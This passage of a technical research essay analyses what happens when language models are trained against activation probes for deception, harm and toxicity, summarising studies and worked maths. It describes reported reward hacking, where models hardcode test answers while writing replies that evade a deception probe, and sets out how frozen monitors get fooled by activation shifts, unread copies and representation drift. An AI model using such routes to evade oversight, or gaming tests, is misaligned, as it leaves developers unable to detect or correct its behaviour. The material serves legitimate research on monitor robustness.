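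For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the target reading be 0, and start from the activation (5, 0, 2), which has a reading of 3. With η = 0.5, the first step leads to (4.1, −1.2, 2), with a reading of 1.5, and the second to (3.65, −1.8, 2), with a reading of 0.75. The steps converge to (3.2, −2.4, 2), a distance of 3 from the start. Lowering the second entry alone would also bring the reading to zero, but would take a move of 3.75. The third entry stays at 2, and the component along (0.8, −0.6, 0) stays at 4.

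Any penalty that depends only on the reading, squared or not, has a gradient along w by the chain rule, including the plain term λ · D(h). A linear probe's reading has no lower limit, so the plain term keeps pushing it down for as long as training lasts, whereas a penalty that is zero below the threshold stops pushing there. If the detector reads several directions, the gradient is a weighted sum of them, so it stays inside the row space. With the squared penalty, descent then ends at the closest activation that gives all the target readings.

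### From activations to weights

Training changes weights, and activations move as a result. The simplest case is a single layer, h = Ax + b, with input x, weight matrix A and bias b. The gradients are

∇L with respect to A = (w · h − c) w xᵀ

∇L with respect to b = (w · h − c) w

Every column of w xᵀ is a multiple of w, so the update to A has rank one. Training on many inputs doesn't raise the rank, because every update has w as a factor, so the total is w vᵀ for some vector v. If β is the total change in the bias along w, the activation for any input x′ moves by (v · x′ + β)w. The part of the activation at right angles to w therefore stays the same for every input, including those outside the training data.

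Changes to the weight matrix A and to the bias affect other inputs differently. Suppose that training on the input (2, 1) alone lowers its reading by 3, entirely through A. The reading for another input x′ then falls by 3(x · x′)/|x|², where x is (2, 1). It falls by 1.2 for (1, 0), stays the same for (1, −2), and rises by 3 for (−2, −1). A change in the bias shifts all activations equally. If a developer penalises high readings on deceptive replies and only the bias changes, the readings for honest replies fall by the same amount. Every reply might then fall below the old threshold, but the frozen probe would still rank deceptive replies above honest ones exactly as well as before. Choosing a new threshold would restore the detector.

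Fine-tuning real models sometimes produces shifts close to this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, using LoRA, which trains a low-rank addition to the weights. They recorded the vector that this addition contributed at 20 tokens each of a training example and an unrelated passage. Almost all of these vectors lay along a single line. They also trained one fixed vector in place of the LoRA weights, and it did as well or better on three of their four tasks. In one of those tasks, where the model learns what an unnamed function does, different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity, so several different shifts can solve the same problem.

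*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for image models. Adding fixed vectors to a base model's activations raised its PickScore, which estimates how much people will like an image, by 1.416 points, while random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.704. Neither study trained against a detector, so they show only that training can work through a nearly constant shift in activations.

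### A property with many copies

The two-copy example extends to a layer that stores a property in m equal copies. The activation is (1, 1, …, 1) when the property is present and (0, 0, …, 0) when it is absent, and the probe reads only the first entry. Gradient descent on the penalty ends at (0, 1, …, 1), after a move of length 1. Clearing every copy would take a move of length √m. When m = 100, that length is 10, so the state that keeps 99 copies is ten times closer than the state with none. If later layers use the average of the copies, their input falls only from 1 to 0.99, and the network behaves almost as before.

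This result depends on the probe reading only one copy. If the probe instead weights all 100 entries equally, with w = (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), the reading starts at 10 and descent brings every entry to zero. The closest clean state is then the one without the property, so training against the probe removes the property, as the developer hoped.

A probe trained on these activations would be of the second kind. If its weights start at zero, the 100 identical entries give 100 identical gradients, so the weights stay equal. The example applies best to copies that the probe cannot read or did not need, such as copies in another layer, at other tokens, or in a nonlinear form. Jiang's refitted probes almost always recovered the answer after the original direction was removed, so real layers do contain readable copies outside a trained probe's direction. Those copies were not equal and noise-free, though,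 and nobody has measured how far apart the two kinds of clean state are in a large model.

### When the task needs the property

So far the penalty has acted alone, and the unread copies have survived because nothing moved them. A task loss can move them. Suppose later layers use the average of two copies and the task requires that average to be 1:

L = ½((h₁ + h₂)/2 − 1)² + (λ/2)h₁²

At (1, 1) the task loss is zero, so the first step lowers only h₁. The average then drops below 1, and the task gradient pushes both entries up equally. The penalty holds h₁ down but doesn't affect h₂, so descent ends at (0, 2), where both terms are zero and the copy the detector doesn't read has doubled. With 100 copies, the other 99 each rise to about 1.01, and the total move has length 1.005, compared with 1 if only h₁ changed.

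The outcome is different when the task can use only the direction that the probe reads. The loss is then ½(h₁ − 1)² + (λ/2)h₁², which has its minimum at

h₁ = 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 9, this is 0.1. Here the task and the detector conflict, so the developer's choice of λ determines how much of the property remains. If the model performs the task better without the property, both terms reduce it.

In a real network, the layers after the probe also train, and they can ease this conflict. Suppose the output is a₁h₁ + a₂h₂, where a₁ and a₂ are weights in a later layer, and the task again requires an output of 1. One way to satisfy both terms is to shrink h₁ while a₁ grows. With h₁ = 0.1 and a₁ = 10, the reading is a tenth of its original value and the output hasn't changed. Gradient descent can also amplify a small copy in h₂, which the probe doesn't read, but in this small model it can't create that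 copy if h₂ and a₂ both start at exactly zero. The gradient for h₂ is proportional to a₂ and the gradient for a₂ is proportional to h₂, so both stay there. If both start at 0.01, they grow for as long as the task error lasts.

### Earlier layers and shared weights

The single-layer result, that everything at right angles to w survives, fails in deeper networks. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to all the weights that produce it. A small step on input x changes the activation for x′ by approximately

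−η (w · h − c) J(x′) J(x)ᵀ w

For a single layer without a bias, J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is x · x′ times the identity matrix, so the activation moves along w. With more layers, the product is a general matrix, and the activation can move in many other directions. On the training input, a small enough step still lowers the penalty, but it also changes the rest of the activation.

This can make a model remove what the probe detects instead of evading the probe. In a simple example, an earlier layer computes one number z, and the next layer copies it twice, as h₁ = a₁z and h₂ = a₂z. The values z, a₁ and a₂ all start at 1, and the probe reads h₁.

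- If only z trains, both copies go to zero together and the property disappears.
- If a₁, a₂ and z all train, a₁ and z shrink at the same rate while a₂ stays at 1, so h₁ = z² and h₂ = z. By the time the probed copy has fallen to 0.01, the other copy has fallen only to 0.1.
- If the task also needs h₂ to equal 1, a₁ goes to zero, z settles near 0.79 and a₂ near 1.27. The probed copy is gone and the other one is intact.

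A penalty on one copy is therefore more likely to damage the rest when the copies share an upstream source, but a task that uses the property works against this. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in a language model.

Some evidence shows that fine-tuning affects a model well beyond the inputs and layers where one might expect the smallest change to occur. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow data that makes them misbehave broadly. Activation shifts on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated evaluation prompts.

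Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, located such changes by depth. The models judged whether a German text was by a person or an AI, and Laubrock scored how well their answers separated the two. A score of 0 means no separation, and a negative score means the answers tend to be reversed. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of a model called Apertus scored 0.43. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, lowered this to −0.04. Laubrock then joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. With the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the score was 0.59. With the first 8 from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, it was −0.50. Replacing the base model's early layers was thus enough to lower the score. Some combined models scored outside the range of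 their two parents, so the exact figures deserve less trust than the pattern.

The position within the prompt matters too. Halfway up the network, swapping the activations of the text's tokens between the two versions made almost no difference, but swapping those of the question after the text transferred the whole effect. A probe on the text tokens at that layer would have missed fine-tuning's effect on the answer.

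### How far gradient descent travels

Gradient descent may end close to where it started even if it doesn't move purely along w. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) proves such a result for models with more parameters than training examples. The linear case works like the derivation above. Every gradient lies in the row space of the data, so the component of the parameters orthogonal to that space never changes, and descent ends at the parameters closest to the starting point that fit the data exactly.

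For nonlinear models, let f(θ) be the list of the model's outputs on the training data, y the list of targets and θ₀ the starting parameters. The theorem concerns a ball of radius 4|f(θ₀) − y|/α around θ₀ and has three conditions:

1. Throughout the ball, the singular values of the derivative matrix of f lie between α and β. These are the factors by which a parameter change can be stretched on its way to the outputs, so no combination of outputs is too hard to move.
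2. The derivative matrix doesn't vary too much within the ball.
3. The step size is small enough.

Gradient descent then reaches a solution with zero loss, whose distance from θ₀ is at most 4β/α times that of the closest solution. The same bound applies to the length of the whole path, so descent takes a fairly direct route. A smaller step size reduces the factor to β/α. Any solution within the region where the first condition holds is at least |f(θ₀) − y|/β away from θ₀. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that when gradient descent uses one random example at a time, the parameters stay in a similar neighbourhood with high probability.

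We can apply this to a detector by letting f contain both the readings and the task outputs. If the network can satisfy both, and the theorem's conditions hold, training will reach a solution at most 4β/α times as far from the start as the closest one. But this bound is too loose for the argument. In the 100-copy example, the state without the property is only ten times as far away as the closest clean state, which the bound already allows when β/α = 2.5. The bound also applies to distance in weights, where the gap between the two kinds of state may be larger or smaller than it is in activations.

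The conditions are also restrictive. The paper's proof that neural networks meet them covers only networks with a single hidden layer, fixed output weights, and no more training examples than input features. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi acknowledge a "huge gap" between this result and practical use. A language model trained on trillions of tokens is far outside this setting, although a short round of fine-tuning on a few readings is closer to it.

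### Distance depends on the optimiser

The closest state also depends on how we measure distance. Take a probe with weights (2, 1) and the activation (3, 4), which has a reading of 10. The closest activation with a reading of 5 is different for each of three common measures:

| What the measure counts | Closest activation with a reading of 5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | (1, 3) |
| Sum of the absolute changes | (0.5, 4) |
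| Largest single change | (1.33, 2.33) |

Only the first measure preserves the component perpendicular to the probe's direction. An optimiser that favours one of the other measures would change what the network encodes in that component, even in the one-layer case.

Mirror descent is a family of optimisers that makes this precise. Each member has a convex function ψ, and each step applies the gradient to ∇ψ(u) instead of to the parameters u themselves. The corresponding distance is the Bregman divergence

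D(u, v) = ψ(u) − ψ(v) − ∇ψ(v) · (u − v)

When ψ(u) = ½|u|², the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance and mirror descent is ordinary gradient descent. When ψ(u) = Σ uⱼ log uⱼ, the divergence is a form of KL divergence. *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (Azizan, Lale and Hassibi, 2019) shows that in linear models, each mirror descent method converges to the solution closest to its starting point, as measured by its own divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why this holds for least squares. The total change in ∇ψ lies in the row space, which is exactly the condition for the closest point.

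For nonlinear models, Azizan and colleagues prove an approximate version, provided that training starts near the set of solutions. They also trained image classifiers with several optimisers from the family, using several starting points, and measured the distance from every starting point to every solution. In every case, the solution an optimiser reached was closer to its own starting point, measured by that optimiser's divergence, than any other solution they found. On new images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a version that discourages large individual weights did better than ordinary gradient descent, and a version that favours sparse weights did worse.

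Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method. Adam divides the average gradient for each parameter by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. If the gradient for a bias vector always lies along w, Adam changes every entry by the same amount, apart from the sign and the effect of a small constant added for stability. For a probe with thousands of weights drawn from a bell curve, the resulting movement makes an angle of about 37 degrees with w. Lowering the reading by 5 units then also moves the activation by nearly 4 units at right angles to w, in a direction with no particular connection to the property. The derivation's result that only the component along w changes therefore holds for plain gradient descent, but only roughly for Adam.

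The same dependence appears in classification. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that, for one class of networks, gradient descent with momentum, Adam and the newer optimiser Muon each tend to maximise a margin, but the norm used to measure the margin depends on the optimiser.

### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

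In reinforcement learning, closeness can also be measured between the model's outputs before and after training. The model samples its own replies, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that, among all the ways to earn full reward, this process is biased toward the one whose outputs stay closest in KL divergence to the original model's.

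The argument starts with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose we sample replies from a model and keep only the rewarded ones. The kept replies follow the original distribution, restricted to rewarded replies and rescaled to sum to 1. Of all distributions that contain only rewarded replies, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. A policy gradient step, the basic update in reinforcement learning, moves the model towards this distribution. Repeatedly rescaling and then fitting the model to the result leads to the fully rewarded policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

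For example, suppose a detector's reading enters the reward, with no gradient passing through the detector. At the start, 90% of the model's replies are deceptive and flagged, 8% are deceptive and unflagged, and 2% are honest and unflagged. The reward is 1 for an unflagged reply. The closest fully rewarded policy is 80% deceptive and 20% honest, at a KL divergence of ln 10 (about 2.3 nats) from the starting policy. A fully honest policy is at ln 50 (about 3.9 nats). If the 8% and 2% were swapped, training would end with a mostly honest model. Closeness in KL therefore preserves the proportions that the model already had among its rewarded replies, and doesn't favour evasion as such.

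The proof assumes that the set of possible replies is finite, that the policies form an exponential family (a class of distributions with a convenient geometry), and that at least one policy in that family always earns the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the policies a neural network can represent don't generally form such a family, so exact convergence may fail.

Their experiments support the tendency. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. In the science task, training on the model's own samples moved the model less in KL, with or without negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the difference in forgetting to training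 on the model's own samples rather than to explicit KL penalties. However, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that one form of self-distillation does not share the tendency toward small KL. In that method, the model samples its own replies but learns from a teacher's probability for each token.

To find out which measure of change matters for forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network on a task with many equally good answers. If the network was shown a handwritten even digit, any even digit was a correct answer, and likewise for odd digits. They measured how much the network forgot about a second task, recognising clothes, and how well each measure of change explained the differences in forgetting between runs.

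| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the original model from the trained one | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the opposite order | 0.93 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL explained less, with an R² of 0.71. The low figures for weights and activations mean that a network can change a lot internally without forgetting much, or forget a lot after a small internal change. Activations can also change while outputs stay the same. For example, rescaling a neuron and compensating in the next layer changes a frozen probe's reading but leaves the KL at zero. A preference for small KL therefore puts no direct limit on how far the reading can move. It favours solutions that preserve the model's behaviour, and if that behaviour includes deception, the solution with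 the smallest KL keeps as much of it as the reward allows.

In one comparison, reinforcement learning kept activations more like the original model's than supervised fine-tuning did. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a measure of whether the same inputs remain neighbours was 0.94 between the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning, but 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The theorem does not predict this difference because it concerns only outputs.

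### Good solutions near pretrained weights

How far training has to travel also depends on what surrounds the starting point. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, examined this for pretrained language models by adding random noise to every weight. They define solution density as the probability that a random change ε improves the model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

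where each entry of ε is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.001. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with model size for several values of m. The successful changes were specialists. Those that helped most with one task tended to harm others, and this specialisation also increased with size.

If states that do the task, keep the property and give a clean reading were similarly common near large models, training would not have to move the weights far to reach one. This is an extrapolation, because Gan and Isola did not test any detectors. How near such states are also depends on how distance is measured, since the same noise per weight moves a larger model farther in total. Noise of 0.001 per weight adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 22 for half a billion weights and about 179, or eight times as far, for 32 billion.

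Some of the improvement was also superficial. Gan and Isola's method tries several thousand random changes to a model, keeps the 50 best, and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. With a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose 19.0 percentage points from fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 points from correcting wrong answers.

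Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains of this voting method but explained them differently. Changing a single block of layers gave much of the improvement. They then left the weights unchanged and gave each voter its own fixed set of random numbers, one added to the score of each word in the vocabulary. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, while changing all the weights raised it to 74.7%. The gains seem to come from varied answers, selection on a small validation set separate from the test problems, and voting, without requiring a dense neighbourhood of expert models.

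Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near pretrained weights, and their language experiments only go up to 7 billion weights. But their result weakens the link to detectors, because their random numbers act after the last layer and so leave every activation and probe reading unchanged for any given text. Finding many nearby models with better scores is therefore weak evidence about how many nearby models have different readings.

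### Probes on later versions of a model

Developers often continue to train a model after someone has built a probe for it, which shows directly how activations move when no detector is part of the loss. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model.

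The training prompts were grouped so that each group used the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos measured how far the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated between the base model and its successor, and how well the old probe still worked on prompt groups left out of its training.

| Successor | Rotation | Change in AUC |
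|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 30.5° to 35.1° | −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Chat models | 17.1° to 33.6° | −0.006 to +0.027 |

The probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on their base models, so their AUCs barely fell. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the AUCs changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Small losses remain possible because there were only 450 training prompts and the test groups overlapped.

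A rotation of 30 degrees should make the old probe worse at separating the two classes. If the classes formed round clouds of equal size and only the rotation changed, the probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the successor, which is 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. It actually kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights and so does not affect its reading. This is consistent with random displacements, which are nearly all at right angles to any given direction. Directions built in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

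A probe that ranks prompts well on a second set can still misclassify many of them. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set, the base models' own probes caught only 19% to 34% of the unsafe prompts in the second. At the default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on the reasoning models the range was 38% to 68%.

The available checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning alone could not serve as a test, because their activations had hardly moved from those of the base model (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). None of these successors had trained against the probe either. Ordinary fine-tuning does not specifically push activations along the probe's direction w, whereas a penalty on the probe's reading does so at every step. A probe that still works after distillation may therefore fail quickly once its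 reading is part of the loss.

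## What happens when models are trained against a detector?

In experiments that train a model against a probe, the outcome depends on whether the probe is also updated during training and whether gradients pass through it. The earliest of these experiments used a detector that was updated during training, but its readings were still misleading.

### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to train text encoders whose output reveals nothing about a writer's race, gender or age. The encoder, a small recurrent network, turned each tweet into a vector. One classifier used the vector for an ordinary task, such as predicting whether the tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the hidden attribute from the same vector. A layer between the adversary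 and the encoder reversed the sign of the adversary's gradient, so the encoder was trained to make the adversary's predictions worse while the adversary was trained to improve them. Each group supplied half of the tweets, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, so by that measure the method worked. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same vectors. The new classifier reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Results were similar for the other attributes, even though the adversary's accuracy was always close to 50%.

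| Main task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed very little of the gender and age information that a new classifier could find. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some cases, but nothing removed the attributes completely. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

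An adversary can be at chance even when a classifier could recover the attribute from the vectors. Suppose the encoder stores the attribute as 1 or −1 in a single entry, and the adversary reads that entry with a positive weight. If the encoder swaps the signs, every prediction becomes wrong. The adversary then learns a negative weight, and the encoder swaps the signs again. Over the whole cycle the adversary is right half the time, but a new classifier trained on the vectors from any one moment could be right every time. Elazar and Goldberg don't establish that their networks behaved this way. They ruled out one other explanation, that the encoder had removed the attribute only from the tweets it trained on, and found that the tweets new classifiers consistently got right tended to contain rarer words.

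The level-set argument predicts this kind of result, in which the detector gives a clean reading although the property is still present. But the property here is information in a vector, and the encoder had no control over the tweets. A language model writes the text that the detector reads, so it can also respond to the penalty by writing different text.

### Training through a frozen probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a direct test with language models. Two of the models readily help with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse. At each of 50 steps, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and a probe reads every token of the answers. If z is the reading and positive values indicate harm, the loss for that token is

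max(0, 1 + z)

so the penalty stops once the reading is −1 or lower. The gradient passes through the probe into the model's weights. A KL penalty on unrelated, harmless conversations limits how much else changes.

With a frozen probe, this loss fell to zero but the models stayed harmful. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much useful help a reply gives with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40. The probe's readings for harmful and harmless replies fell together until both were on the safe side of the threshold. In Llama's activations, the two groups remained apart, but both moved in the direction −w. A refitted linear probe separated harmful from harmless text about as well as before training, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral (0.88 before) and 0.90 on Llama (0.89 before).

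This is the clearest success of the level-set argument. The movement closely matches the one-layer derivation, in which a change in the bias shifts every activation along w without changing their ranking. The detector failed because of its threshold, but its readings for harmful and harmless replies still differed.

### Keeping the probe up to date

In the same study, the researchers repeated the training but kept updating the probes. After every update to the model, they ran it on a fixed set of 750 harmful and 750 harmless labelled texts and trained the probes further on the resulting activations. This time harmful compliance fell substantially, and scores on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed close to the original model's. Discarding the probes and training new ones at each step worked about as well.

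Updating the probe during training prevents the model from lowering the loss just by shifting all its activations. Suppose harmful replies have a reading of 2, harmless ones a reading of −2, and the threshold is 0. Shifting every activation by −3 along w gives readings of −1 and −5, which reduces the loss to zero. But a probe trained on the shifted activations puts its threshold halfway between the two groups, at −3, so the harmful replies are again 2 above the threshold. The updated probes in the experiment rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, so they were adjusting to more than a shift.

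Elazar and Goldberg's adversary also kept learning, yet their encoder retained the information while the adversary's accuracy fell to chance. The results may differ because the language model could change what it wrote. The probe learns from a fixed set of labelled texts, and the loss applies only to the model's own replies. A model that answers a harmful prompt with harmless text therefore gets a low reading without having to change how it encodes harm.

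The models did write different text, though not always what a developer would want, since the probe penalises harm but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is a very flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Outright refusals made up at most 1% of replies at the checkpoints the researchers selected, while garbled text made up a large share, especially from Mistral.

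The study also trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and measured how often it avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure. This honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with 16 linear probes per layer. The model's replies stayed coherent. The researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts that produced the reported scores, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller.

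After training, they fitted new linear probes to see whether they could still detect the property:

| Training | Mistral, harm | Llama, harm | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Against updated linear probes | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Against updated sets of 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

These AUROCs hardly changed, but the test texts came from the same datasets as the probes' training texts. The AUROCs show that the models still encode the difference between harmful and harmless text written by others, but not whether a probe would catch a harmful reply that a retrained model writes itself. The retrained models also wrote fewer such replies to test.

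The level-set argument does not predict the improvement in behaviour. Varying the number of harm probes from 1 to 64 made little difference on Mistral, and the activations that all 64 probes classify as clean can still fill a region with the full 4096 dimensions. Harmful states may well exist in that region, but 50 steps of training mostly led to harmless or useless text. Longer training or a stronger incentive to be harmful might give a different result.

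### The same probes used in two ways

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two methods of training Gemma 3 1B with frozen toxicity probes. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic internet comments, and the loss included the probe's estimate of whether the model's activations were toxic. The gradient passed through the probe.

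The second method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a chosen reply more likely relative to a rejected one. For every prompt, the model wrote five replies. The probe's only role was to pick the least toxic as the chosen reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. A comparison run picked the replies with an ordinary toxicity classifier, which reads only the text.

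Before training, the model gave toxic replies to 22% or 23% of prompts. After training, Wehner and Fritz tested both refitted probes and probes they had kept out of training.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from 1 probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, penalties from 10 probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |
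| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probe penalty barely reduced toxicity during imitation, whereas DPO reduced it a lot whether a probe or a text classifier chose the replies. Ten probes reduced toxicity no more than one with either method, although they preserved detection better than one under DPO. The ten probes differed from each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weights. But ten directions still leave almost all of the activation's dimensions unconstrained, so the dimension count is no reason to expect a large benefit from the extra probes.

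With imitation, the probe used in training kept an AUC of 0.942. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered all the readings but left their order mostly unchanged, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The harmfulness experiment showed the same pattern.

The DPO results are harder to explain. Detection got worse when no probe was involved and held up when probes chose the replies. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences based on probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probes read. But under DPO the model trains only on pairs of texts, whichever detector chose them. Perhaps a probe picks pairs that already differ along its direction, so the model can learn the preference without reorganising its activations.

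These results also come from a single run per condition, with 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. In the text-classifier run, refitted probes did worse than held-out ones, which shouldn't happen if the new probes had enough data. The comparison is better evidence that the training method matters than for any particular explanation of why.

### Rewards without a gradient through the probe

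In reinforcement learning, let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the reply y. If the reward is a task score T(y) minus a penalty on the reading, the expected reward is

J(θ) = E[T(y) − λD(h_θ(y))]

where the average is over replies the model samples. Its exact gradient has two parts:

∇J = E[(T(y) − λD(h_θ(y))) ∇log π_θ(y)] − λE[∇D(h_θ(y))]

The first part changes how likely each reply is. The second changes the activations the model computes for a reply it has already written, which lowers the detector's reading without changing the text.

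Policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, compute only the first part. They treat the reading as a fixed number attached to each reply. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that no term in these updates passes through the probe. Training can still favour replies that happen to get low readings, but it cannot directly teach the model to write the same reply with different activations. Activations can still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the activations and the text.

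With this kind of training, the mix of replies that the model already writes matters a great deal. Suppose 50% of its replies are honest, 47.5% are deceptive and flagged, and 2.5% are deceptive but missed by the probe. Honest replies earn a task score of 0.6, and deceptive ones earn 1 because they cheat. A flagged reply loses λ. If training also charges β for each unit of KL divergence from the original model π₀, the best policy is

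π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where R is the reward after the penalty. For this example, it gives the following proportions:

| KL coefficient β | Detector penalty λ | Honest | Deceptive, flagged | Deceptive, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.0% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 62.7% | 32.7% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 92.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 26.8% | 0.0% | 73.2% |

A large penalty removes the flagged replies, and a large KL coefficient β keeps the rare cheating replies that the detector misses from becoming dominant. When β is small, the extra task score for cheating affects how common the missed replies become more than their initial rarity does. If honest replies also scored 1, the missed replies would stay one-twentieth as common as honest ones for any β.

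### When honest policies emerged

Taufeeque and colleagues found this pattern in four real models. They used programming tasks in which a model could see the test that would score its code. It could write a function that solves the problem or one that just returns the answer the test expects (hardcoding). They lowered the reward based on a deception probe's reading.

Some training runs produced honest models, while others produced models that still hardcoded answers but wrote replies with low detector readings. The readings stayed low even when the researchers computed the activations with the original model, so the new text was enough to lower them without a change in the encoding. Larger KL and detector penalties made honest models much more likely. With both penalties high enough, honest models passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

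Periodically retraining the probe made little difference to how honest the models became, but in the harmfulness experiment, training worked only when the probe was updated. The two results are consistent if a frozen probe fails because of the gradient through it. Without that gradient, little pushes activations across the threshold, so an updated probe has less to correct.

The level-set argument explains the failures only if we apply it to texts instead of activations, since many different replies give the same detector reading on a fixed model. We can't use it to predict when training produces the honest models, which depends on how often the original model writes honest replies and how well those replies score.

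### Representation drift

Probes can fail during reinforcement learning even if nobody trains against them. Taufeeque and colleagues added a length penalty to one of their environments, so that hardcoding answers earned the most reward. They then tested probes trained on other kinds of deception. For hardcoded answers, the AUC of these probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a probe that scores below it tends to rank honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones. A new probe trained on examples from the same task scored 1.00.

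This drift occurred without any probe penalty, and adding a penalty did not make it larger. The level-set argument explains how the old probes could fail while the information survives, but it doesn't explain why the drift happens when readings don't affect training. A random displacement wouldn't explain it either, because it would hardly change the readings. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests barely lost accuracy when transferred to later versions of a model.

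After training, the models also endorsed hardcoding as acceptable more often, in 45% to 65% of responses, up from 10% to 40%. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the models came to represent it as honest behaviour. If so, some of the detector's low readings may be correct. Liars' Bench requires a lie to contradict the model's beliefs, so a model that considers hardcoding legitimate may not be lying when it presents the code as a solution, though it still does what the developer wanted to prevent. In Shapiro's terms, hardcoding before and after training might not be two realisations of deception, because only the first may be deception.

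Even general deception probes trained after the reinforcement learning did badly on hardcoding. Refitting a probe therefore isn't enough if its training examples come from other situations. The probe with an AUC of 1.00 needed labelled examples of hardcoding, and a developer who doesn't know about a kind of misbehaviour has no labelled examples of it.

### Reading a frozen copy of the model

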